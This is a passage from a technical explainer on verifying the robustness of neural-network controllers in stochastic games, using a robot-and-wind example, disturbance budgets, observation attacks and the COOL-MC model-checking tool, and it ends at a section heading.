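# Verifying the robustness of learned controllers in stochastic games with adversarial disturbances

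## Controllers, stochastic games and the two requirements

A controller, also called a policy, is a rule that picks an action for a machine in each possible state. Engineers increasingly obtain such rules by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, collects a numerical reward after each one and adjusts a neural network until the rewards are high. The trained network often works well, but nobody can tell from its weights when it will fail. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) describe the lack of rigorous guarantees as a major barrier to deploying such controllers in safety-critical settings such as autonomous driving and energy systems.

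Formal verification tries to prove, using a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, that a controller meets its requirement whatever a hypothetical opponent does. The controller no longer learns, and the model gives the probabilities of what happens next for every state and action. The opponent may interfere after the controller has decided, for instance by overriding its action or falsifying what it observes. The requirement may be safety, which means staying out of bad states, or reachability, which means getting to the goal. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the controller must satisfy the requirement with a probability above a given threshold.

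The opponent can represent disturbances that involve no malice, such as the actuator faults, control noise and wind considered in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026). One could also treat these as random events, but that requires the probability of a fault, which is often hard to estimate. Averaging over runs can also hide a decision that a single mishap would turn into a disaster. Modelling the disturbances as an opponent requires no such probabilities, but it is pessimistic. Grover and colleagues object that a fully adversarial model can rule out efficient routes unnecessarily, and they prefer to ask how many disturbances it takes to defeat a controller. Both approaches require a model, either existing or learned from data, and a proof is of little use if the model is bad.

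### A robot beside a drop

For example, a robot starts in a corridor with a drop along one side and has to get through it. Its controller has one move for each place. Disturbances are gusts of wind, and a gust replaces the controller's move.

| State | The controller's move leads to | A gust leads to |
|---|---|---|
| c, the corridor (start) | G with probability 0.8, e with 0.2 | e for certain |
| e, the edge | c for certain | B with probability 0.5, G with 0.5 |
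| G, the goal | final | final |
| B, fallen | final | final |

The safety requirement is that the probability of the robot completing a run without falling must be greater than 0.7.

Without wind, the robot meets this easily. None of the controller's moves leads to B, so the probability of falling is 0. The robot also reaches the goal with probability 1. Let x be the probability of reaching G from c. The robot moves directly to G with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2 it goes to e and returns to c, where its probability of reaching G is again x. So x = 0.8 + 0.2x, which gives x = 1. The robot could keep moving between c and e forever, but the probability of missing G on n attempts in a row is 0.2 to the power n, which is about 3 in 10,000 after five attempts and approaches zero as n grows. The robot takes 1.5 steps on average to reach G from c.

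### Testing on sampled runs

The usual way to check a trained controller is to run it many times. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that supports several refinements of this approach. In search-based testing, an optimisation algorithm searches for starting conditions under which the controller fails. Metamorphic testing is useful when the correct behaviour is unknown but testers know how it should change with conditions. For example, a landing spacecraft should use more thrust if gravity doubles. Adversarial testing feeds the controller misleading observations, such as an altitude reading that is too high. Any failure these methods find is conclusive for the simulator used, but failures may still exist when a search finds none.

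Statistical model checking quantifies that uncertainty. The tester simulates finitely many runs, counts the failures and computes an error bound that holds with a chosen confidence. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) gives the standard formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality. For an absolute error d and confidence 1 − α, the tester needs n = (1/(2d²)) · ln(2/α) runs, rounded up. An error of one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence takes 26,492 runs, and reducing the error to a tenth of that takes a hundred times as many. The method's main attraction is that the number of runs does not depend on the size of the model.

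Many trained controllers fail even this kind of check. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) tested 25 ready-made controllers from a public collection, covering four simulated walking machines, on randomly drawn scenarios. A controller passed if the test established, with 99 per cent confidence, that the probability of an unsafe scenario was at most 1 per cent. Six passed, but none of the four for the humanoid machine did. Sampling may also be the only option for machines like these. Curcio and colleagues point out that for general nonlinear dynamics with continuous uncertainty, it is undecidable whether any controller meets given safety and performance limits in every scenario.

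Such a certificate, however, covers only a distribution of scenarios that the tester fixed beforehand. Suppose the robot's simulator sends a gust at 1 per cent of all steps, independently of everything else. Let f and h be the probabilities of falling from c and from e. The robot gets from c to e with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208, so f = 0.208h. At e, a gust comes and knocks the robot down with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and without a gust the robot goes back to c, so h = 0.005 + 0.99f. This gives f ≈ 0.0013, or one fall in about 760 runs. Any reasonable number of sampled runs would indicate that the robot meets its requirement by a wide margin. But an opponent can start every run with a gust at c and another at e, which happens in only about one in 10,000 sampled runs.

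Gross and colleagues treat random noise as a special kind of adversarial attack because both expose the same sensitivity of the controller to particular inputs. They seem right about this weakness, but their argument does not extend to probabilities, which are what a requirement with a threshold constrains.

A tester can also try to sample the opponent's behaviour. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) gave the first sampling algorithm with guarantees for games in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*. It often produces reasonably precise results within minutes, whereas an earlier method for the one-player case would have had to simulate for longer than the age of the universe on some systems with 12 states. They had to assume that the tester can choose the opponent's moves, or that the opponent plays fairly during the test. Otherwise the opponent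 could hold back its best moves, and the samples would not include them.

### Chains, decision processes and games

The undisturbed robot is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state, and no player chooses actions. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a player chooses among several actions in some states, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A stochastic game has two players, here with opposed aims. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes MDPs as the typical model of an agent in a random environment, and stochastic games as a more recent extension of the same verification techniques.

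Written out, a turn-based stochastic game consists of

- a finite set S of states, made up of the states S₁ in which the first player (the controller) chooses and the states S₂ in which the second (the opponent) does;
- a finite set A of actions, with a non-empty set Av(s) of available ones for each state s;
- a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

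For every state s and every action a available in s, the probabilities T(s, a, s′) sum to 1 over all s′. If S₂ is empty, the game is an MDP. If in addition every state has a single available action, it is a Markov chain. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ s₂ … in which each step has positive probability.

In a turn-based game, only one player chooses in each state. In a concurrent game, both players choose at once, each without knowing the other's choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. The robot's game is turn-based because the controller commits to its move before the opponent decides whether to send a gust.

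In general, a policy is a function from the history of the run to a probability distribution over the available actions. The opponent has one too, and the literature usually calls both players' policies strategies. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, so its action probabilities at e are the same on every visit. A deterministic (or pure) policy always assigns probability 1 to a single action. "Send a gust whenever the robot is at e" is memoryless and deterministic. "Send a gust at e on the second visit only" needs memory, and "send a gust at e with probability 1/2" is memoryless but randomised.

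A trained controller can be memoryless or use memory. An ordinary feed-forward network maps the current input to an action, so it is memoryless if that input identifies the state. Recurrent networks carry an internal state from step to step, and Marzari and colleagues count verifying recurrent networks among the field's open problems. If the memory has only finitely many settings, the standard approach is to make the setting part of the state, which makes the controller memoryless in the enlarged model.

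Fixing the controller leaves an MDP in which only the opponent chooses, called the induced MDP. Fixing the opponent's policy as well leaves a Markov chain, in which every event of interest has a definite probability. If that policy is memoryless and chooses action a in state s with probability σ(s, a), the chain moves from s to s′ with probability Σ σ(s, a) · T(s, a, s′), where the sum is over the available actions. For example, if the opponent sends a gust at c half the time, the robot moves from c to e with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

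An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available there, in which play can continue forever. Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues (2018), in *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, require that none of the chosen actions has any chance of leaving the set and that these actions provide a path from each state in the set to every other. With probability 1, a run of an MDP eventually settles in some end component. For the undisturbed robot, the only end components are the final states G and B. Adding the opponent creates another. If the opponent sends a gust at every visit to c and none at e, the robot moves between c and e forever, neither falling nor arriving. The opponent can keep this up alone because the controller is fixed. In a game where both players are free to choose, staying inside an end component requires both to cooperate, as Ashok and colleagues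 note.

### What counts as failure

Let B now stand for the set of bad states and G for the set of goal states. Grover and colleagues define the two requirements as follows:

- safety: Pr(never enter B) > p
- reachability: Pr(eventually enter G) > q

Neither requirement has a deadline, so both apply to runs of unlimited length. We can assume that the states in B and G are final, as they are for the robot, because nothing after the first visit can change whether a run meets the requirement.

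Each run either enters B at some point or never does. The two probabilities therefore add up to 1, an identity that *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) uses to treat safety as the complement of reachability:

Pr(never enter B) = 1 − Pr(eventually enter B).

Substituting this into the safety requirement gives 1 − Pr(eventually enter B) > p, or equivalently Pr(eventually enter B) < 1 − p. So safety fails if some opponent can make the probability of reaching a bad state at least 1 − p. For the robot, p is 0.7, so the controller fails if some pattern of gusts makes the robot fall with probability 0.3 or more. Exactly 0.3 counts as failure because the probability of not falling must be above 0.7. Requiring "at least p" instead of "above p" would need only minor changes to the analysis.

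Similarly, reachability fails when some opponent can make the probability of never entering G at least 1 − q. The opponent has to cause a visit to B to break safety, but it can break reachability by keeping the robot from ever entering G. A robot stuck between c and e fails to reach G, just as a fallen one does.

Both requirements judge a controller by its worst case. If the controller is still open to choice, there are two optimisations, one inside the other: the controller wants the highest probability it can guarantee, and the opponent wants the lowest to which it can hold the controller. Kelmendi and colleagues write the outcome for reachability, called the value of a state s, as

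V(s) = sup_σ inf_τ Pr(eventually enter G) = inf_τ sup_σ Pr(eventually enter G),

where σ ranges over the policies of the controller, τ over those of the opponent, and every run starts in s. (Here sup and inf are the least upper and greatest lower bounds, in effect the maximum and the minimum.) By the second equality it makes no difference which player has to announce its policy first. Safety gives the same kind of game with the roles exchanged: the opponent tries to reach B and the controller tries to prevent it.

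For these two aims, each player in a turn-based game with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is both memoryless and deterministic. It is therefore unnecessary to check a controller against all of the infinitely many policies available to an opponent that has unlimited memory and can randomize.

The result has two main origins. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced games in which the players move simultaneously and play has a positive chance of stopping at every step. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry on stochastic games, every such game has a value and both players have stationary (memoryless) optimal policies. Those policies may have to randomise because, as in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit a predictable player. *The complexity of stochastic games* (Condon, 1992) studied the turn-based version, played on a graph whose vertices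 belong to the maximising player, the minimising player or chance, apart from two final vertices. Players don't need to randomise in the turn-based version, but they may need to in concurrent games. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) explains that in concurrent games the player who wants to reach the goal may have no optimal policy, only randomised ones that come arbitrarily close to the value.

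For verification, this means that the worst opponent is one of finitely many. The robot faces four candidates, since the opponent either sends a gust or does not at each of c and e. It also means that some opponent attains the worst probability, so comparing that probability with 1 − p settles the question even when the two are equal. Trying every candidate soon becomes impractical, because two choices in each of 50 states give more than 10¹⁵ of them. Value iteration and linear programming, the practical methods, compute the worst probability without listing opponents. The result also depends on the opponent being free to interfere as often as it likes. If the number of gusts is limited, the opponent can benefit from remembering how many are left, and Grover and colleagues give examples in which no memoryless opponent does as well.

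## How disturbances become moves of an opponent

The robot's table has one column for the controller's move and another for a gust. Grover and colleagues generalise this arrangement into what they call a stochastic game with disturbances. They take an ordinary stochastic game and add

- a finite set Aᴰ of disturbance actions, separate from the ordinary actions A;
- a set Avᴰ(s) of available disturbances for each state s of the controller;
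- a transition function Tᴰ, where Tᴰ(s, d, s′) is the probability that disturbance d in state s leads to state s′.

Whenever play is in one of the controller's states s, the opponent picks either an available disturbance or ⊥ (no disturbance). If it picks ⊥, the next state s′ follows the usual probabilities T(s, a, s′) for the controller's action a. If it picks a disturbance d, the next state follows Tᴰ(s, d, s′) and the controller's action has no effect.

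Tᴰ does not depend on the action that the disturbance replaces. It can therefore model a gust that sends the robot to e whatever action it chose, but not a weak motor that carries out half of every command. The restriction matters less for a finished controller. If the controller is deterministic and memoryless, it has only one command in each state, so Tᴰ can describe the disturbance's effect on that command.

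The environment may also make moves, such as another vehicle choosing its route. Grover and colleagues keep these moves in the opponent's states S₂ and define a separate policy for the disturbances. Since both policies work against the controller, a single opponent can choose both the moves and the disturbances.

### The robot's induced MDP

To check a memoryless controller, we delete every action at its states except the one it picks, and leave all the disturbances in place. For the robot, this gives the following induced MDP:

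| State | Opponent's choice | Leads to | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | no gust | G with probability 0.8, e with 0.2 | 0 |
| c | gust | e for certain | 1 |
| e | no gust | c for certain | 0 |
| e | gust | B with probability 0.5, G with 0.5 | 1 |

Grover and colleagues give every disturbance a cost of 1, so the total cost of a run is the number of disturbances, and the long-run average cost per step is the disturbance frequency. They do this partly because precise costs are hard to assign. Someone who knows that gales are rarer than breezes could give gales a higher cost, but some of their algorithms would then need changes.

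They prove that each way of playing against the controller in the original game corresponds to exactly one policy in the induced MDP, and that the two give every finite run the same probability. So nothing is lost by working with the smaller model. The robot's four candidate opponents achieve the following:

| Gusts at | Probability of falling | Probability of reaching G |
|---|---|---|
| neither c nor e | 0 | 1 |
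| c only | 0 | 0 |
| e only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The controller fails its safety requirement, since 0.5 is above the permitted limit of 0.3. Gusts at both states harm safety most, but gusts at c alone harm reachability most.

### Copies of the states for a limited budget

Suppose now that the opponent can send at most k gusts in a run. Its options at c then depend on how many gusts it has left. The state c doesn't include that number, so Grover and colleagues add it. A state of the new model is a pair (s, i), where s is a state of the original model and i is the number of disturbances remaining, so the new model contains k + 1 copies of the original. Play starts in copy k. A disturbance moves play from copy i to copy i − 1, and all other transitions stay in the same copy. In copy 0, the opponent can no longer interfere.

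If the controller is still open to choice, the construction needs something more, because in a turn-based game only one player can choose in each state. Grover and colleagues therefore insert an intermediate state (s, i, a) that belongs to the opponent. When the controller picks action a in (s, i), play moves to (s, i, a) with certainty. There the opponent chooses ⊥, and play continues according to T(s, a, s′) in copy i, or it chooses a disturbance d, and play continues according to Tᴰ(s, d, s′) in copy i − 1. The result is an ordinary stochastic game, to which all the standard theorems and algorithms apply. (The intermediate states also work without the copies. Grover and colleagues use that version, with the costs attached, for the average number of disturbances.)

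For the robot, whose controller has nothing left to choose, the copies alone are enough. Play never returns to a higher copy, so we can work out the greatest probability of falling from copy 0 upwards:

| Gusts left | Starting from c | Starting from e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With one gust left, the opponent should wait at c in case the robot slips to e by itself. This happens with probability 0.2, and the gust then has an even chance of making the robot fall. Using the gust at c would move the robot to e but leave no gust to knock it down. With two gusts left, the opponent should use one at c immediately, so the best move at c depends on the counter. The controller withstands one gust per run but not two. A third gust would add nothing, because 0.5 is already the worst that an unlimited opponent can do.

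### Random, unlimited or counted

The obvious alternative is to give gusts a probability. In *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study an agent that intends one action but sometimes issues another by mistake. For each state and intended action, they assume a known distribution over the actions issued, for example 0.9 for the intended action and 0.04 and 0.06 for two others. Their test case is a robot that builds an arch out of blocks and may pick up the wrong block or put it down in the wrong place. The error probabilities become part of the transition probabilities, so if the surroundings are otherwise predictable, the controller faces an MDP. Fixing the controller then turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

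How often would random gusts have to hit our robot before it failed? If every step brings a gust with probability ε, the robot goes from c to e with probability 0.2 + 0.8ε, and its probability of falling is

f = 0.5ε(0.2 + 0.8ε) / (1 − (1 − ε)(0.2 + 0.8ε)).

This reaches 0.3 at ε ≈ 0.63. The controller would pass in weather with gusts at 60 per cent of steps, but two well-timed gusts make it fail.

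An unlimited opponent finds that weakness but can make the problem unsolvable. *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (Samuel, Mallik and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that serves coffee in an office and sometimes drives through spilled water, which makes its movements imprecise. If the model allows for spilled water everywhere at all times, no controller can guarantee that the coffee is delivered. If the model ignores spilled water, the robot may bump into a door frame. Samuel and colleagues want a controller that is correct under normal disturbances and also withstands as many large ones as possible, which in practice means keeping the robot away from door frames.

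Counting also shows which of a controller's decisions are brittle, and Grover and colleagues say this helps people explain or repair the controller. Besides the difficulty of estimating probabilities, Samuel and colleagues object that, with random noise, the best achievable probability of success does not show whether the controller would certainly succeed if no large disturbance came. That seems a minor drawback, since one can repeat the calculation with the disturbances switched off.

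The other two models are still useful. If engineers have measured how often an actuator fails, random noise is the only one of the three models that yields a failure rate. A budget of two gusts is hard to interpret without knowing whether two gusts come every hour or once in ten years. The budget also does not depend on the length of a run. Two gusts may be more than enough for crossing a corridor but far too few for a machine that operates for a year, where a disturbance frequency makes more sense.

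The unlimited opponent suits an attacker who has taken over the actuator and can interfere at will. It also needs no copies of the model, and a controller that passes against it passes for every budget. It therefore seems sensible to try the unlimited opponent first and count disturbances only if the controller fails.

Some models combine chance with an opponent. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the opponent take over with probability α at each step and choose the worst possible action. With α = 0.01, our robot is as likely to fall as it is with random gusts at 1 per cent of steps, because every gust makes a fall more likely and so the opponent uses every chance it gets. The two probabilities would differ if some gusts blew the robot away from the drop, because the opponent would not choose those gusts.

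### Origins in games without probabilities

The idea of counting disturbances comes from *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances* (Dallal, Neider and Tabuada, 2016). The paper studies a safety game on a finite graph without probabilities, in which the controller tries to avoid unsafe vertices. It adds disturbance edges, which start at the controller's vertices and can override its moves, and shows how to compute a controller that tolerates as many disturbances as possible.

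*Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) extended the method to many other requirements, including some about what must happen infinitely often. The vertices from which the controller can win then fall into three groups: those from which it can tolerate only a fixed number of disturbances, those from which it can tolerate any finite number but not infinitely many, and those from which it can tolerate infinitely many. The number of times the algorithm calls a solver for the game without disturbances grows linearly with the size of the graph, so counting disturbances adds only polynomial overhead. Later work extended the idea to infinite graphs, in *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019), and to continuous machines, for which Samuel and colleagues generate the disturbance edges automatically.

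Neider and colleagues stress that disturbances are rare events, not the moves of an antagonist. This distinction makes little difference to their definition of resilience, because a controller counts as resilient to a given number of disturbances only if it wins every play with that many, including those where they come at the worst moments. No opponent has to choose those moments, since the definition already covers every such play.

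Once the requirement is a probability threshold, a single run can no longer violate it. Checking the requirement takes the probability over all runs, which is undefined until something determines when disturbances occur. In Grover and colleagues' game, the opponent's policy determines their timing.

Including the probabilities can also change how many disturbances the opponent needs to break the controller. If the robot's game includes only which moves are possible, one gust is enough, because the robot may slip to the edge and the gust may then blow it over. With the probabilities included, this happens in at most 10 per cent of runs, and the opponent needs a second gust to exceed the limit.

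### Small changes to every action

A disturbance that replaces the whole action is a good model of a sudden push. Other influences, such as a load heavier than the one the controller trained with, change every action a little. Tessler and colleagues model these with a weighted average. The controller chooses a, the opponent chooses b, and the machine carries out (1 − α)a + αb.

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead let the opponent add a perturbation δ to the controller's action, with each component of δ at most ε in size. With ε = 0.1, the opponent can change a steering command of 0.3 to anything from 0.2 to 0.4. It may do this at every step, and it plans its perturbations together over the whole run. As before, fixing the controller leaves an MDP, whose moves are now the possible values of δ. Nie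 and colleagues evaluate the controller by a recursion that takes the minimum over δ at each step, because training a separate opponent to solve the MDP takes additional simulation.

These models limit only the size of each disturbance, whereas Grover and colleagues limit only the number of disturbances. A controller can be robust under one limit but not the other. One could impose both limits by using the values of δ as the disturbance actions in the model with budget copies.

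### Falsified observations

The opponent can also interfere with what the controller observes instead of with its action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this as a state-adversarial MDP. In each true state s, the opponent picks a state ŝ from a set N(s) and shows it to the controller. For example, N(s) might contain the positions within the error of a satellite navigation receiver. The controller chooses its action as if it were in ŝ, but the action takes effect in s.

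For a finished memoryless controller, this too gives an induced MDP, whose moves are the false states. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, give its transition probabilities as

T̂(s, ŝ, s′) = Σ π(ŝ, a) · T(s, a, s′),

where the sum is over the actions a, and π(ŝ, a) is the probability that the controller picks a when it sees ŝ. They use the model to find the opponent that most reduces the controller's reward, but the formula does not involve rewards, so it works equally well for the probability of reaching a bad state.

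Suppose there is no wind, and the robot steps forward when it sees c and sideways, away from the drop, when it sees e. The opponent can make c look like e and e look like c. A forward step from e leads to G with probability 0.8 and over the drop with probability 0.2. A sideways step at c runs into the wall, so the robot stays where it is. To make the robot fall, the opponent should leave c unchanged and make e look like c. The robot then falls with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it still meets its safety requirement. But if the opponent makes c look like e at every visit, the robot keeps stepping into the wall and never reaches the goal.

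Controllers without neural networks can also have this weakness. In the 2021 paper, a controller for a small grid of cells stored the best action for each cell in a table. An opponent that could shift the observed position by one cell made the controller run into a trap repeatedly. For larger problems, the opponent was a trained network. It made two simulated walking machines move in the wrong direction, whereas an earlier strong attack had only stopped them. A trained opponent may miss the worst case, so a controller that survives it has passed a hard test but has not been proven robust.

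Choosing a good controller is much harder when the controller cannot see the true state. Even against a known opponent, it faces a partially observable MDP, in which past observations help it infer the true state. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that a randomised controller can do better than every deterministic one, and that there may be no memoryless controller that is best from every state. The theorem that both players have optimal memoryless deterministic policies assumes that both can see the state, so it does not apply here. It still applies when checking a fixed memoryless controller, because only the opponent is choosing and it sees the true state.

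The same 2020 paper gives a quick bound on the loss of discounted reward that avoids solving the MDP. Discounted reward is a sum in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. False observations can reduce this sum by at most K · D, where D measures how far they can change the controller's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K = 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R, where R is the size of the largest reward. For γ = 0.99, K is about 19,800 R, although no two discounted sums can differ by more than 200 R. The bound is therefore useful only if D is below about 0.01, but for a deterministic controller D is 1 if any permitted false observation changes an action. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prove that deleting weights from a network can only tighten a bound of this type. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose, and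 tightening it does not necessarily make the controller more robust.

### Moving in turn or at once

The outcome can depend on whether the opponent sees the controller's action before choosing its own. Suppose a robot has to move one place to the right. At every step the robot and its opponent each choose heads or tails, and the robot moves if the choices match. If the opponent sees the robot's choice first, it picks the other side and the robot never moves. If they choose at the same time, the robot can toss a fair coin. It then moves with probability 1/2 at each step whatever the opponent does, so it eventually reaches its goal with probability 1.

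In *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Niu and Clark (2019) use a similar example to argue for randomised controllers against attackers who tamper with control signals. In their version, each player chooses "move" or "stay", and the robot moves only if both choose "move". An opponent that always chose "stay" would block the robot even if the controller randomised, but the argument is right for the matching game. Their attacker knows the controller's policy, including its probabilities, but not the action it draws at the current step.

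The order of the controller's and the opponent's moves makes no difference for a deterministic controller, because an opponent that knows the policy and the state can work out the action. It can matter for a controller that randomises, as those trained by some common methods do. For such a controller, the two versions of Grover and colleagues' construction are not quite equivalent. In their definition of the game, the opponent decides using the past run and the current state, without seeing the action just drawn, whereas in the intermediate state (s, i, a) it can see that action.

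A controller might toss a fair coin to choose between a move that reaches the goal and a move that ends in a fall, while a gust leads to either outcome with probability 1/2, whichever move was chosen. If the opponent cannot see the result of the toss, the probability of a fall is 0.5, with or without a gust. If it can, it sends a gust only when the controller has chosen the move that reaches the goal, and the probability of a fall rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

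The two models of Tessler and colleagues differ, for a related reason, in whether the controller may need to randomise. In one, the opponent takes over with a fixed probability α, so the machine carries out either the controller's action or the opponent's at each step, and the effect of each action does not depend on the other. The controller gains nothing by being unpredictable, so a deterministic one is good enough. In the other model, the machine carries out a weighted average of both actions. The effect of each action then depends on the other, and the best controller may have to randomise.

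A gust of wind does not depend on what a motor is about to do, so it is more realistic to have the controller and the opponent choose simultaneously. Letting the opponent see the controller's action first is more cautious, because it can only make the opponent stronger. Any guarantee obtained that way therefore also holds when both choose at once.

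## Building a checkable model from a neural-network controller

The robot's induced MDP was easy to write down because a table lists the controller's move in each state. A trained network has weights instead of a table. However, a model checker, a program that computes whether a model meets a requirement, needs only the network's action in each state that can occur, which we can get by running the network on those states.

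The construction needs a model of the surroundings that gives T(s, a, s′) for every state and action. It begins with a list containing only the starting state and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a state s from the list on which the network has not yet run.
2. Run the network on s to get its action a.
3. Record the probabilities T(s, a, s′), and add every s′ with positive probability to the list unless it is already there.

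The procedure stops once the network has run on every state in the list, which is guaranteed to happen if the model is finite. The recorded probabilities form the Markov chain of the controlled machine. This chain uses no approximation of the network and includes only the states that the controller can reach.

For the robot, the list starts with c. At c the network outputs "forward", which adds G and e. At e it outputs "sideways", which leads back to c. The chain therefore has three states and does not include B.

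With an opponent, step 3 must also add the successors of every available disturbance, so a gust at e puts B on the list. Adding disturbances only after the chain is finished can fail, because a disturbance can push the machine into a state it would otherwise never visit, and the network has to be run there too.

The state-by-state construction uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works for any architecture. Other tools analyse the network's weights to determine whether any input in a given region, such as all sensor readings within some error, leads to an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and regard it as the most mature approach. It can cover infinitely many inputs, but exact methods take exponential time in the worst case, and it checks only a single decision, not its consequences. The state-by-state construction accounts for those consequences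 but needs a finite number of states, so controllers with real-valued states require other methods.

Building the model also requires the network to give the same output each time it runs on the same state. If the controller randomises, the model includes the successors of every action the controller might choose, weighted by the network's probabilities. Gross and Spieker (2024) verified controllers of this kind in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

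### COOL-MC

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented an open-source tool that joins reinforcement learning to Storm, a widely used probabilistic model checker. The user describes the surroundings in a language called PRISM, where each command gives a condition, an action and its possible outcomes. The robot's move at c would look like this:

`[forward] s=c -> 0.8:(s'=G) + 0.2:(s'=e);`

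COOL-MC can train a network on this model or take one trained elsewhere. It then builds the chain state by state, and Storm computes the probability in question. Users write requirements in a logic called PCTL. The robot's safety requirement becomes P<0.3(◊B), where ◊ means "eventually". The formula P≥0.99(¬collision U goal), where U means "until", combines safety and reachability by requiring that the machine reach the goal without a collision on the way, with probability at least 0.99.

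On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the tool gave these results:

| Environment | States in the full model | States under the controller | Building (seconds) | Checking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 | 0 |
| Crazy Climber (Atari game) | 57,344 | 8,193 | 175 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 | 314 |
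| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 | failed |

Fixing the controller removes most of the taxi model's states because little in the taxi's surroundings is random. In the collision task, where an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid, it removes almost no states. The million that remain match the number of ways to place three objects on a 10 × 10 grid, so every arrangement can occur. The controller reduces the number of transitions to about a quarter, from 119 million to 29 million, as expected when it chooses one of four actions in each state. The laptop that had run out of memory on the full model could handle this smaller one, but a 20 × 20 grid would have 64 million arrangements.

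An opponent would undo part of this saving, since its disturbances bring back states and transitions that the controller had excluded.

### Attacks on what the controller observes

To include an opponent that falsifies observations, the construction runs the network on every state ŝ in the permitted set N(s) and adds the successors of all the resulting actions. False observations that lead to the same action have the same effect, so the opponent never has more choices at a state than there are actions. For the robot whose opponent could make c and e look like each other, the construction runs the network twice at each place, and Storm would return the 0.04 probability of falling found earlier.

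However, the number of runs can become very large. If the opponent can shift each of n whole-number features by up to ε, each state has (2ε + 1)ⁿ observations to try. With ε = 1, that is 3 observations for one feature and 59,049 for ten.

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) added this construction to COOL-MC and let the opponent falsify one feature at a time, at any or every step. They compared the exact worst case with a common attack, the fast gradient sign method. This attack uses the network's weights to find the direction in which a small change to the observation most weakens the network's preference for its chosen action, then shifts the observation by ε in that direction. They applied it separately to the same single feature and to the whole observation.

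The controllers were networks with four layers of 512 neurons. The taxi had to complete two jobs without running out of fuel, the smart-grid controller had to balance renewable and other energy, and the stock trader had to avoid bankruptcy. The table shows how much each attack raised the probability of an unwanted event:

| Event | Falsified feature | Exact worst case | Gradient, one feature | Gradient, all features | Exact check (seconds) |
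|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi out of fuel with a passenger | fuel level, by up to 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 25 |
| Taxi drives for ever with a passenger | "done" flag, by 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 9 |
| Collision within 100 steps | obstacle position, by 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 65 |
| Blackout within 100 steps | non-renewable output, by 1 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 2 |
| Bankruptcy | selling price, by 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 15 |

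Without an attack, the two taxi events and bankruptcy had probability 0. The paper gives 0.1 for a collision and 0.2 for a blackout, but these look like misprints for about 0.01 and 0.02, because an increase of 0.98 from 0.2 would take the probability above 1.

A tester using only the gradient attacks would have judged the stock trader fairly robust, but an opponent that plans ahead bankrupts it in four runs out of five. The gradient attack is designed to change the current action, whether or not the change brings bankruptcy closer. It did slightly better than the exact check in two rows only because it could falsify all features at once, while the exact check finds the worst case for falsifying one feature.

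The models were small. In the tool paper from the same year, the taxi model has 8,576 states, the stock market model has 14,760 and the smart-grid model has 271. For the collision task, the gradient attack on one feature took 213 seconds, longer than the exact check, but the attack needs less memory because it produces a Markov chain instead of an MDP.

Gross, Simão and colleagues also tried to repair the taxi controller by training it for another 5,000 episodes while attacking the "done" flag. Attacking that flag then had no effect, but attacking each of the other features now raised the probability by 1. A repaired controller therefore needs to be checked again in full.

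They call a controller robust if no permitted attack changes the probability by more than a chosen amount α. By this definition, a controller that fails half the time without an attack can still be robust. Checking a requirement with a probability threshold therefore takes the worst probability under any permitted attack, which the same computation provides.

### Later applications and the limit on size

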